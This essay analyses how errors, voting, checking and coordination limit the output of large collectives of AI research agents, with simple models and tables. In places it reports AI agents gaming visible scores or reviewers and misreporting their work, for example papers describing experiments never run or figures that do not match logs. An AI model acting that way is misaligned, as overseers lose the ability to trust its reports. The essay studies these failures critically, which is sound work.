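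Researchers still spend much of their day on execution, such as applying a known change to many files. But if the procedure is fully specified, an ordinary program can usually do it with less compute, as it could for this puzzle. Voting is most useful for steps that require some understanding of language but have a clear right answer, such as reading error logs to find which runs crashed because they ran out of memory.

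### Making agents different

A laboratory could use several different models instead of copies of one, but they need to be of similar quality. When Chen matched models for accuracy, votes among three different models beat votes among three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. But across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models of mixed quality, the majority vote scored about ten points lower than the trio's best model on a hard benchmark.

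Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same trade-off. Mixing five models of similar accuracy gave 6.6% less error than using teams of copies of each one, but none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model. This is a problem for a laboratory whose best model is well ahead of its others. If the laboratory adds other models anyway, *Hidden Clones* (2026) suggests holding a vote within each model family and then one between families, so that the copies don't outvote the other models.

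Varying the prompts is easier but seems to do less. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried to make voters on competition mathematics differ by giving them different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, but it didn't help. Fortuna and Bertalanič got about 4.6% less error by giving each agent a different template for breaking down the question, but that result could be due to chance. When they made the models' outputs more random, the answers varied much more, yet the team's error changed by about 1% at most. When copies discussed their answers, disagreement fell by 93% over three rounds, but the error they shared stayed the same. So how much agents disagree is a poor guide to how independent their errors are.

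Training could make a bigger difference. Trammell expects AI teams to become more varied than human ones because neural networks are far more malleable than brains. A laboratory could fine-tune agents differently or let them keep learning from different experience. Nobody seems to have shown that this makes research agents' errors independent, and related models can still make very similar errors. In Kim and colleagues' data, a Llama model that reads images and a related text-only Llama model chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong. But their developer wasn't trying to make them err differently, so this is weak evidence of what deliberate training could achieve.

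The most promising approach for research may be to give identical agents different information. Two copies that read the faulty scoring script may both overlook the blank answers. A third copy that never sees the script and counts the correct answers in the model's raw output would find 600 out of 1,000 and report 60%. It could still make the same mistake as the script's author, but not from reading the author's code.

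That copy would lose a vote against the other two. The same thing happens with different models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. To benefit from the agent that is right, a group needs a way to recognise a correct answer other than counting votes.

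## What checks catch and cost, from proofs to open-ended research

A checker is anything that accepts or rejects a result, such as a test, a proof assistant, another agent or a person. It may accept a wrong result, which other agents can then build on, or reject a right one, in which case the collective loses the work behind it. A checker's value depends on how often it makes each kind of error and on how much time, computing and expert attention each check takes.

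How far to trust an accepted result also depends on what share of the submitted results are right. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, only 100 of them right, and a checker accepts 90% of right results and 10% of wrong ones. It accepts 90 right results and 90 wrong ones, so half of the new entries in the shared log are wrong. If 500 of the results had been right, the same checker would have accepted 450 right ones and 50 wrong ones, and 90% of the new entries would be right. Acceptance by the same checker is therefore weaker evidence on hard problems, where most attempts fail.

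If a second, independent checker with the same error rates goes over the 180 accepted results, it keeps 81 right ones and only nine wrong ones. It has far fewer results to examine than the first checker did, so a laboratory can make the second check slower and more careful. However, the two checks together reject 19 of the 100 right results. The second check also helps less if both checkers miss many of the same errors, as copies of one model do.

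### Why retrying has a limit

An agent whose result fails a check can try again. In the example with 100 right results in 1,000, an agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts a result needs 5.6 attempts on average, and the accepted result is right half the time, compared with 10% without a checker. Further attempts can't raise that figure above one half, because an accepted result is equally likely to be right whether it came from the first attempt or the fiftieth. Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out this limit in 2024 for language models that generate programs until one passes an imperfect set of tests. The limit would not exist if the checker never accepted a wrong result, and even an agent that was right once in a thousand attempts would eventually get a right result accepted.

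Retrying can make the log less reliable when some problems are harder than others. Suppose an agent's attempts are right 50% of the time on half the problems and 1% of the time on the rest, and the checker has the same error rates as before.

| Attempts allowed per problem | Problems with an accepted result | Accepted results that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 75% |
| 3 | 58% | 70% |
| 10 | 84% | 57% |
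| No limit | 100% | 49% |

After a few attempts, nearly all the easy problems have an accepted result, and most results the checker accepts after that are wrong. Results that pass on the tenth attempt are right only about 10% of the time. If a wrong result did as much harm as a right one did good, the agent should give up on a problem after three attempts. The harness has to apply any such limit to the total attempts by all agents, because a thousand agents that each try a problem once are as likely to get a wrong answer accepted as one agent that tries a thousand times.

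These figures assume that the checker's errors are random. Real tests tend to have fixed gaps, and an agent that can see its score may exploit a gap without intending to. Bespoke Labs designed the AutoResearchExam benchmark with this in mind. Agents spend 24 hours on each of 29 machine-learning research tasks, trying to improve a score they can see, while the benchmark tracks how quickly they improve on a hidden test. A laboratory could also keep a test hidden, but it would have to replace the test from time to time, because each time it uses the test to pick a winner, it selects slightly for luck on that test.

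### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics has the strongest checks. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, puts proof assistants at the top of its ranking of checks. Software tests and physical experiments come next, and human judgment and models' opinions are near the bottom.

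With a proof assistant such as Lean, errors don't build up along a chain. Thousands of agents could each prove a lemma that relies on other agents' lemmas, and Lean would reject any proof with a gap in it, so the last theorem would be as secure as the first. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. A person can check that separately, usually with much less work than checking the proof would take, because the statement tends to be far shorter.

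Getting results into formal language is the harder part. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the unformalized results could contain errors. Anyone who wants to build on those results has to use weaker checks, such as testing a claimed inequality numerically at many points, which can easily miss a point where it fails. *The Agentic Researcher* gives agents instructions for such symbolic and numerical checks, but its users still have to review the proofs themselves.

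Few results in AI research are theorems, so proof assistants can check little of a laboratory's work. But they show that a collective can grow without its errors growing too, if the check is reliable and easy enough to run at every step.

### Tests for software

A software test runs a program on chosen cases and compares the output with the expected output. Once someone has written the test, repeating it after every change takes almost no effort. According to Ding and colleagues, several of the clearest successes of AI-driven discovery are systems that work this way. One of them, FunSearch, ran every program that a language model proposed through an automatic evaluator and produced mathematical advances.

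But a test covers only the cases that someone thought of. The faulty script in the earlier example would pass every test until one included a blank answer from the model. An agent that forgot blank answers when writing the script will probably forget them again when writing the tests.

Even where tests are easy to run, agents don't always produce code that works. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's coding agents complete research tasks without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same study, gives a rate of 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests.

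That last figure matters most for error accumulation because those environments are used as checks. A fault in one can distort the score of every model run in it. If agents usually can't build a sound environment alone, people have to build or inspect them, so a collective that wants ten times as many checks needs much more human time. But the rates are rising quickly. OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, although staff may also have changed which tasks they hand over.

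### Human review

Agents already produce more work than their users can read closely. According to iXBT, agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per OpenAI researcher each day, up from half a working day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. If every hour of agent work needed ten minutes of review, a typical researcher would spend 7.6 hours a day reviewing. At two minutes per hour, review would take about 1.5 hours a day. Whether human review becomes a bottleneck therefore depends heavily on how much of the work people can safely leave unread.

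TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Still, OpenAI's researchers clearly think agents are worth the trouble. When the company asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The questions were hypothetical and the researchers like these tools, but they also knew first-hand how much checking the tools require.

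In the wider software industry, much of the extra coding activity from AI doesn't reach users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A review queue could explain this pattern, but so could agents writing a lot of unneeded code or teams putting more changes into each release. The figures alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

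Human reviewers also make many mistakes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe two experiments at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organizers sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again. If each paper deserved one verdict, one committee was wrong every time they disagreed, so the committees' average error rate was at least an eighth, and higher if they both misjudged some of the same papers.

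Kirgis and colleagues report that rising submissions have led conference organizers to match papers to reviewers automatically, and that many reviews now come from people who lack experience or don't know the subject. This partly supports the premise that checking gets harder as output grows. But unlike a conference, which can't choose how many papers people send it, a laboratory can stop producing results that it has no means to check.

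### Experiments with a score

In a lot of machine-learning research, an experiment can check a claim. Someone fixes a goal, such as a lower error on held-out text, and any agent that claims an improvement has to train a model and measure the result. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest of this sort, contestants try to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy on eight Nvidia H100 chips in as little time as possible. According to METR (2026), four recent contributions were credited to AI agents in the contest's record as of April 2026.

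The AI company Hugging Face tried something similar on a larger scale. It gave an agent 11,000 hours of H100 time to find the best mixture of data for training a model that handles images and text, with the model, training code and evaluation fixed. The agent's mixture raised the score from 58.8% to 62.8%. The company's staff had arrived at the 58.8% mixture after more than 200,000 H100 hours of experiments and comparisons. The agent started from their findings, so the comparison favors it. It also ran experiments to challenge some of those findings, and it discovered flaws in the benchmarks. An agent that inherits a false result can expose it if the agent has a good metric to optimize and enough computing to test the result.

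Agents have also done well on weak-to-strong training, an AI safety problem in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, as people might one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Kirgis and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes an experiment called the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, in which parallel agents looked for better training methods. The researchers who ran it scored each method by how well the stronger model performed, and reported that the agents improved on a limited human comparison. These methods could be scored with a number, but it is much harder to judge whether a safety method would work on a dangerous model.

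Successes like these are hard to generalize from. METR (2026) warned in July that reports of agents' contributions to AI research are biased towards successes, and that the size of those contributions is hard to compare with human effort.

A score can still mislead when runs vary by chance. Suppose scores from identical training runs have a standard deviation of one point, and agents test changes that do nothing. The best of 100 such changes will look about 2.5 points better than average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2 points better, so a larger collective finds bigger false improvements. When each run takes little compute, agents can easily filter these out by rerunning the top scorers. Rerunning the top ten out of a thousand adds only 1% to the number of runs, and most false improvements will disappear on the second try.

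Full-scale experiments are much harder to rerun. A-EVO Lab, which uses agents to improve the training of models, reports that each of its trials takes several weeks on Nvidia's H200 chips. The lab began with specialised agents for data, training and evaluation, which handed partly finished work to one another like a human team. This didn't scale, because each handover passed on unmeasured random variation along with the intended change, and the lab could no longer tell reliably which changes had helped.

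Its solution was to make each piece of work depend less on the others. In each round, eight identical agents start from the same training setup, which a person has audited and no agent may overwrite. One agent runs the setup unchanged to measure the noise, and the other seven each explore a different kind of change. Checking therefore takes up a modest, constant share of the agents, about an eighth. Another drawback, which is harder to measure, is that the agents can't automatically build on the previous round's best result.

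Even a sound score doesn't help agents think of something good to test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which asks agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the model has never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents had to match its performance gains but didn't have to rediscover it. Their best efforts reached 15% of those gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

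Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with the subtitle "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". An overstated write-up does little damage in a test like this, because anyone can compare the claim with the measured 15%. Other agents couldn't make that comparison if a collective's log held only the write-ups.

### Research that only experts can judge

Many important questions in AI research have no score. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two of these, taken from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was how the personas that language models take on are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model for tables has drifted from what the model expects. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, and access to GPUs. The human researchers who wrote the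 papers then reviewed the agents' work.

Reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and a large literature review, and had started from ideas much like the human researchers'. But they dropped those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as findings. In the paper on drifting data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found nothing useful, and concluded that no such signal would work, which the expert reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

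The researchers had given the agents several AI reviewers, whose final reports identified many of the faults that the human experts later stressed. One reviewer pointed out that a null result from six hand-designed statistics didn't establish that no advantage existed. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The serious objections arrived alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. So a collective can't assume a fault has been fixed just because a reviewer has noticed it.

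The agents also gave too much weight to their most lenient reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research? (2026)* concludes that this reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". Being able to choose among several checkers gives an agent another way to retry until its work passes.

This doesn't show that AI reviewers can tell good research from bad. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in any round of revision, but a reviewer that rejected everything, including good papers, would have the same record. Both papers deserved rejection, so the study couldn't measure how often the reviewer turns down good work.

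The mistakes in these papers would be hard for a collective to correct. A false improvement attracts attention, so some agent will probably try to build on it and find that it doesn't work. But if the log wrongly says that an approach failed, other agents will leave it alone, and nobody is likely to discover that the test was too small. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs and code that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents readily gave up more marketable claims when the evidence went against them.

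The reviewers judged only two papers, knew that AI had written them, and had their own answers to the same questions. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software gave similar results. Both models are now several releases old. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, but those tasks weren't open-ended research projects of this kind.

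The sample was small partly because each review took days of work by an expert who had already spent months on the same question. The agents had needed only six days to produce the papers. With reviews this slow, a laboratory that ran a thousand such projects would need hundreds of experts just to read the results.

Turning expert judgment into something a machine can apply also takes a lot of work. For PaperBench, a test of whether agents can replicate published AI papers, OpenAI and the papers' original authors wrote marking schemes by hand. According to Scale's *OpenAI's PaperBench*, the schemes for 20 papers contain more than 8,300 items, or over 400 per paper. A language model can then do the marking, so the human work per evaluation falls as the schemes are reused. But every new research question would need a new scheme, and nobody can specify in advance what results a new experiment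 should produce.

Checking whether an agent did what its paper describes can take much less work than other parts of a review, because the reviewer only has to compare the paper with the agent's own records. Inc. Russia reported that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University included such a check when they gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. About 114 of the 135 papers failed on research integrity. Most of those described work the systems hadn't done, and some papers also contained figures that didn't match the systems' logs.

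GPT-6 Astra did much better than the other eight systems. It produced 11 papers without violations out of 15, while six of the others produced none. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and models tend to favour work that resembles their own. Scientists who reviewed its verdicts always agreed with it about the direction of the research, but agreed about scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. This is roughly what one would expect if a model can follow a project's aims more easily than it can judge the quality of the work.

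A result can be checked against records only if those records were kept. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Outsiders can do little about missing records, but a laboratory that runs its own collective can have the harness save everything, so it has no good reason to accept a result whose history is missing.

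### Which parts of AI research have cheap checks

The cost of one more check varies enormously across the work of an AI laboratory.

| Work | Main check | Cost of one more check | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making existing code faster | Time it and compare the outputs | Seconds to hours of computing | Cases outside the tests |
| Improving a small model's training | Train it and measure the score | One small run | Gains that vanish in larger models |
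| Changing how a large model is trained | A full-scale trial | Weeks on many chips | Small effects hidden by noise |
| Choosing questions and interpreting results | Expert judgment | Hours to days of an expert's time | Good ideas that look bad, and the reverse |

Agents seem to be strongest where results are easy to check, probably because a reliable score lets an agent discard its failures during a project and lets a developer reward successes during training. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay that accompanied the study by Kirgis and colleagues, predicts quick progress on efficiency for this reason. It argues that progress on such tasks alone probably wouldn't lead to an intelligence explosion. The essay acknowledges that its authors are known for a particular position in that debate.

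If better training methods come mostly from trying many changes and keeping those that improve scores, a large collective could check most of its own work with computing alone. If progress depends on choosing the right question and knowing what a result means, experts have to examine the most important results, and adding agents makes their queue longer. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development falls on each side. According to iXBT, OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and think they are better than AI at picking promising directions. One of them added that he wasn't at all sure this would last.

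Better AI reviewers could make some of that work easier to check. If they can reliably recognise good research, a laboratory could use them both to filter results and to train agents to do better work. But training an agent to satisfy a reviewer gives it a huge number of attempts at passing the review. Unless the reviewer is very hard to fool, the agent will learn to write papers that exploit the reviewer's mistakes, and the same reviewer will then fail to filter those papers out.

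## How errors and checking change the return from adding agents

A simple model can show when errors reduce a collective's output by a fixed share and when they stop the output from growing. The model's numbers are invented, so it illustrates how these limits arise but not where they lie for a real laboratory.

Producing a result takes one unit of an agent's time, and checking it takes another c units, so N agents complete N/(1 + c) results per period. A share e of the results are wrong, and the checks catch a share d of the wrong ones. The rest become uncorrected errors, each of which destroys h right results by misleading the agents that rely on it. This leaves

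net output = N[(1 − e) − h·e(1 − d)] / (1 + c)

Suppose 1,000 agents each have time to produce one result, 10% of results are wrong, and each uncorrected error destroys five right results. Without checking, the agents produce 900 right results and 100 wrong ones. The wrong ones destroy 500 right results, leaving 400. If checking a result takes half as long as producing it and catches 90% of errors, the agents have time for only 667 results, of which 600 are right. About seven wrong ones get past the checks and destroy 33 right results, leaving 567.

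With 10,000 agents, all of these totals are ten times larger. As long as e, h, c and d stay the same, net output is proportional to N, so errors reduce the net output per agent but don't cap the total. A checker that also rejects a fixed share of correct results reduces output per agent further, but the total still grows in proportion to N.

Checking is worthwhile only if errors do enough harm. If each uncorrected error destroyed two correct results instead of five, 1,000 agents would produce a net 700 correct results without checking and 587 with it. The two yields are equal when each error destroys about 3.2 correct results.

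Errors can also accumulate over time, but that doesn't necessarily limit the size of a collective. The 1,000 agents that check their work add about seven uncorrected errors to the log each period. If they remove 5% of the old errors each period, the total levels off at about 133. In a collective ten times larger, it levels off at 1,333, but the log also holds ten times as many right results, so the proportion of errors is the same. If nobody removed old errors, they would eventually ruin the work of a small collective too.

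### When each error does more damage in a larger collective

A wrong result may do more damage in a larger collective because more agents rely on it. Let h = kN, with k = 0.001, so that each uncorrected error destroys one right result for every thousand agents. The formula becomes

net output = [(1 − e)N − k·e(1 − d)N²] / (1 + c)

The damage now grows with the square of N, so it eventually overtakes the useful work. An expression of the form aN − bN² is largest at N = a/(2b), which here means

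N = (1 − e) / (2k·e(1 − d))

With 10% of results wrong and no checking, output peaks at 0.9/0.0002 = 4,500 agents. If checks catch 90% of errors, it peaks at 45,000. The time spent checking lowers output by the same share at any number of agents, so it doesn't move the peak.

| Agents | Net output without checking | Net output with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 593 |
| 4,500 | 2,025 | 2,565 |
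| 9,000 | 0 | 4,860 |
| 45,000 | 0 | 13,500 |
| 90,000 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows zero where the formula gives a negative number. To find the size at which checking starts to pay, set the two outputs per agent equal:

0.9 − 0.0001N = (0.9 − 0.00001N) / 1.5

Multiplying both sides by 1.5 and collecting terms gives 0.00014N = 0.45, so N is about 3,200. A laboratory that tested these checks on a few hundred agents would find that they lowered output, and might drop them shortly before it had enough agents to need them.

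The formula exaggerates the damage because it can count the same result as destroyed more than once. If each uncorrected error instead ruins a random 0.1% of the correct results, output without checking still has a ceiling, but a higher one. It peaks at a net 3,300 results, with about 10,000 agents.

The ceiling on output also depends on how fast the damage grows. Suppose h rises by one each time the number of agents grows tenfold, so that it is 3 for 1,000 agents and 4 for 10,000. Output without checking then peaks at about 370 million agents, a ceiling that few laboratories would reach.

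A bigger problem with the model is that it makes only wrong results matter more as the collective grows, although a right result in a shared log also helps more agents. Suppose that each right result is worth 1 + gN instead of 1. There is then no ceiling if g(1 − e) is greater than k·e(1 − d). With 10% of results wrong and no checking, g only has to be more than a ninth of k, so there is a ceiling only if an error does more than nine times as much harm to each agent that relies on it as a right result does good. That is possible, because the hundredth improvement to a training method usually adds less than the first, while one broken evaluation can invalidate all hundred.

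### When all the work passes through one reviewer

So far, any agent could check any result. Suppose instead that a share s of the work has to pass through one person, or through one agent that merges everybody's changes. If a single agent would finish the whole job in one unit of time, N agents need s + (1 − s)/N units. The speedup is therefore

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction s of the work is serial, the speedup can't exceed 1/s, however many agents there are. If 5% of the work is serial, the limit is 20 times. A hundred agents reach 16.8 times and a thousand reach 19.6, so another 9,000 could add only a little more.

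Near the limit that Amdahl's law sets on speedup, a constant loss from errors barely reduces the speedup. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) multiplies N in the law by an efficiency E, to account for effort lost to coordination and to the randomness of agents' output. If E is one half, a thousand agents do the parallel part of the work only as fast as 500 perfect agents would, but the overall speedup falls only from 19.6 to 19.3. To go much faster, the laboratory has to reduce the serial share of the work.

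Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had to complete 20 programming subtasks, of which 18 were independent in the most parallel version and 16 depended on one another in the most serial version. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, extra agents helped with the parallel version but made almost no difference to the serial one. Teams of GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the predicted limit even on parallel work, but teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short.

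Only serial steps that exist because of errors count towards the limit that errors place on adding agents. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), a sceptical blog post, uses Amdahl's law to argue that AI will speed up science less than people expect. If AI did 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole process would be only about 65% faster. The post lists peer review as a bottleneck, but review may cause only a small part of the delay. If, in the example with a 5% serial share, four percentage points were spent waiting for experiments to finish and one reviewing results, error-free agents would raise the maximum speedup only from 20 times to 25 times.

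Amdahl's law also assumes a job of fixed size. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that output can keep growing if the amount of work increases while the serial part stays the same. His version of the formula gives a thousand agents a speedup of 950 instead of 19.6. It applies if, for example, a research director spends one day a week setting goals regardless of how many agents there are. *The Novelty Bottleneck* accepts that a laboratory could use agents this way to solve more routine problems. But Gustafson's version doesn't apply if the director has to read every result, because the serial part then grows with the work.

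### When everyone has to agree with everyone else

Things get worse if agents have to reconcile their work with all the others. A group of N agents has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so ten agents have 45 and a thousand have 499,500. The computer scientist Neil Gunther added a term for this to Amdahl's law:

speedup = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

Here α covers waiting for a shared resource, such as a reviewer or a locked file, and β covers the time pairs of agents spend making their work consistent. When β is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law with s = α. When β is positive, the speedup peaks at N = √((1 − α)/β) and then falls.

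With α = 0.02 and β = 0.0001, speed peaks at about 99 agents, which together work 25 times as fast as one agent. A thousand agents work only 8.3 times as fast as one, slightly slower than ten agents. Without the pairwise term, a thousand agents would work 48 times as fast as one.

*A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008) derives the formula from a model of broken machines queuing for one repairman, whose repairs take longer the more machines are waiting. All the machines break down at once, which is the worst case because machines that broke at different times would wait less. Gunther compares the pairwise term to Brooks's law, the observation by the software engineer Fred Brooks that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

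Whether a computer system has this problem depends on what its parts share. In *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008), text searches and read-only queries can scale almost perfectly, tasks that need locks queue up, and the pairwise cost appears when separate machines have to keep their copies of the data consistent. Reading old entries in a research collective's log is like a read-only query, but a thousand agents editing the same training code at once are much more likely to have trouble with consistency.

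*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when language model agents worked on a question together, their total token use grew with the square of the number of agents. Performance first rose with the number of agents and then fell. On reasoning subjects such as formal logic, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy dropped substantially between one agent and eight. But these agents were all answering the same question, and a thousand researchers working on different questions wouldn't need to read everything the others wrote.

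If every agent did read every result, output would have a ceiling even without any queue. Suppose reading a colleague's result takes a thousandth of the time needed to produce one. Then c = 0.001N, and with 10% of results wrong, the collective can't produce more than 900 correct results per period. In a large enough collective, the agents would spend nearly all their time reading.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tried to find the best team size directly by having teams of up to 32 agents build eight web applications. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents. This doesn't show that eight was the most productive size, because token use per agent would also fall if a team added agents that did nothing. Total token use rose with every increase in team size, and the comparison didn't measure the quality of the applications.

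### Limiting how far an error can reach

In the model with h = kN, any agent can damage the work of any other. Laboratories can avoid much of this damage by making the work modular. If the agents work in teams of 500 and errors almost never leave a team, each error destroys at most half a result on average, and 100,000 agents have a net output of 85,000 even without checking.

Some work, such as the evaluation script or the default training code, is hard to isolate because everybody uses it. If one error in a hundred is in shared work and the rest stay within their teams, output without checking peaks at about 425,000 agents instead of 4,500. The laboratory could raise the peak further by putting its most careful checks on the shared parts, which are a small fraction of the work.

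The model also leaves out the chance that an agent notices the error. Suppose agents use a wrong result one after another, and each has an independent 10% chance of spotting the error. On average, nine agents are misled before one catches it. This average is the same whether the collective has a thousand agents or a million, so h stays constant and there is no ceiling.

But agents that use a faulty result at the same time can all be misled before any of them reports the error, and copies of one model may share a blind spot. If the copies never notice 1% of the errors that pass the checks, those errors still damage a fixed share of the collective's work. With checks that catch 90% of errors, these rare unnoticed errors would then cause output to peak at about four million agents.

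### Coordinating without a meeting of everyone

A coordinator reduces the number of links among N agents from about N²/2 to about N. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, this counts only possible links, not the resources needed to run the system. In their tests, a coordinated team completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, a popular framework in which agents play different roles. But it used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long. The coordinated team did about as well as the coding agent Claude Code, but was slower.

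One coordinator for a thousand agents would also be a serial step of the kind that Amdahl's law describes. A hierarchy avoids this. If each coordinator manages ten agents or ten lower coordinators, a thousand agents need 111 coordinators and ten thousand need 1,111, so the overhead stays at about 11%. Each tenfold increase in agents adds one level, so messages take slightly longer to travel up and down.

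The closest evidence that this works comes from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin writes that Cursor's agents at first chose their own tasks from a shared file, which only one agent could edit at a time. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three. If waiting for the file was the only cause, α in Gunther's formula was between 0.3 and 0.47, and no number of agents could have worked more than about three times as fast as one.

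Cursor then separated planners from workers. Planners create tasks and can start sub-planners for parts of the project, while each worker completes its own task without talking to the other workers. Lin reports that hundreds of workers could then change the same code at once with few conflicts. Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved. Lin doesn't give the speedup for each number of agents, so we can't tell whether output grew in proportion.

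Poor coordination can cause errors as well as delays. When Mieczkowski and colleagues let agents pick their own subtasks, the median team worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, and the median number of failed tests was 19. For teams with assigned work, the medians were 1.36 times and 4 failed tests. Agents that picked their own subtasks overwrote each other's files without noticing, or started subtasks before the work they relied on was ready. So e may rise with N if nobody coordinates the agents.

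Assigning the work in advance made agents spend longer waiting for the slowest agent, because no other agent could take over its unfinished subtask. The researchers also knew exactly which subtasks depended on which, whereas a planner in research often has to guess.

### Running more checks as the collective grows

In the model with h = kN, a laboratory can also run checks in parallel by having several agents check each result separately. Suppose each check takes half a unit of time and catches 90% of the errors that the others miss.

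| Checks per result | Errors caught | Agents at the peak | Net output at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4,500 | 2,025 |
| 1 | 90% | 45,000 | 13,500 |
| 2 | 99% | 450,000 | 101,250 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 4,500,000 | 810,000 |

Each extra check multiplies the number of agents at which output peaks by ten. A laboratory that keeps adding checks as it grows can increase its output without limit, because checking time per result rises only with the logarithm of the number of agents.

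This stops working if all the checkers miss the same errors. If 2% of errors get past every checker, the peak can't go beyond 225,000 agents no matter how many checks there are.

A constant correlation between agents limits the number of independent opinions they can offer, however large the team. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, find that this number keeps growing if the correlation falls as the team grows. The growth is proportional to the team size, N, if the correlation falls at least as fast as 1/N, and less than proportional if it falls more slowly.

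Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this mostly on small models, in teams of up to 30 agents. On hard arithmetic problems, thirty agents that read each other's answers gave the equivalent of 1.8 different answers, while agents that revised their work alone gave about six. This is a reason to have checkers report their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. But much of the extra variety came from agents being wrong in different ways. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether answers were right or wrong, there was a ceiling whether agents read each other's answers or worked alone. Of the changes they tried, only mixing different models raised it.

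Parallel work also weakens the case for Gunther's peak. In the example above, a thousand agents each produce a result and then reconcile every pair of results, which takes 0.0002 units of time per pair. They lose so much time because the pairs are reconciled one at a time while everyone waits. Suppose instead that any agent can reconcile any pair, and that the laboratory assigns some agents only to reconciling. Ignoring other delays, a thousand agents can then produce and reconcile about 916 results per period, and 100,000 agents about 27,000. For much larger collectives, a hundred times as many agents produce about ten times as much, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, so output has no ceiling.

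### The conditions for a ceiling

Total output is the number of agents, N, multiplied by the output per agent. It has a ceiling exactly when output per agent stays below some constant divided by N, so that each doubling of a large collective cuts output per agent by roughly half or more. If output per agent falls more slowly than that, adding agents always increases total output, but with diminishing returns.

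In the model, the return from adding agents depends on how the harm from uncorrected errors and the time spent on checking change as the collective grows. The harm per result, h·e(1 − d), is the average number of right results that uncorrected errors destroy for every result the agents produce. Everything stays constant except what is shown as changing in the table, and the harm per result starts below 1 − e.

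| As the collective grows | Net output |
|---|---|
| Harm and checking time per result stay constant | Grows in proportion to N |
| Checking time per result grows with log N | Grows almost in proportion to N |
| Checking time per result grows with √N | Grows with √N |
| Checking time per result grows with N | Approaches a ceiling |
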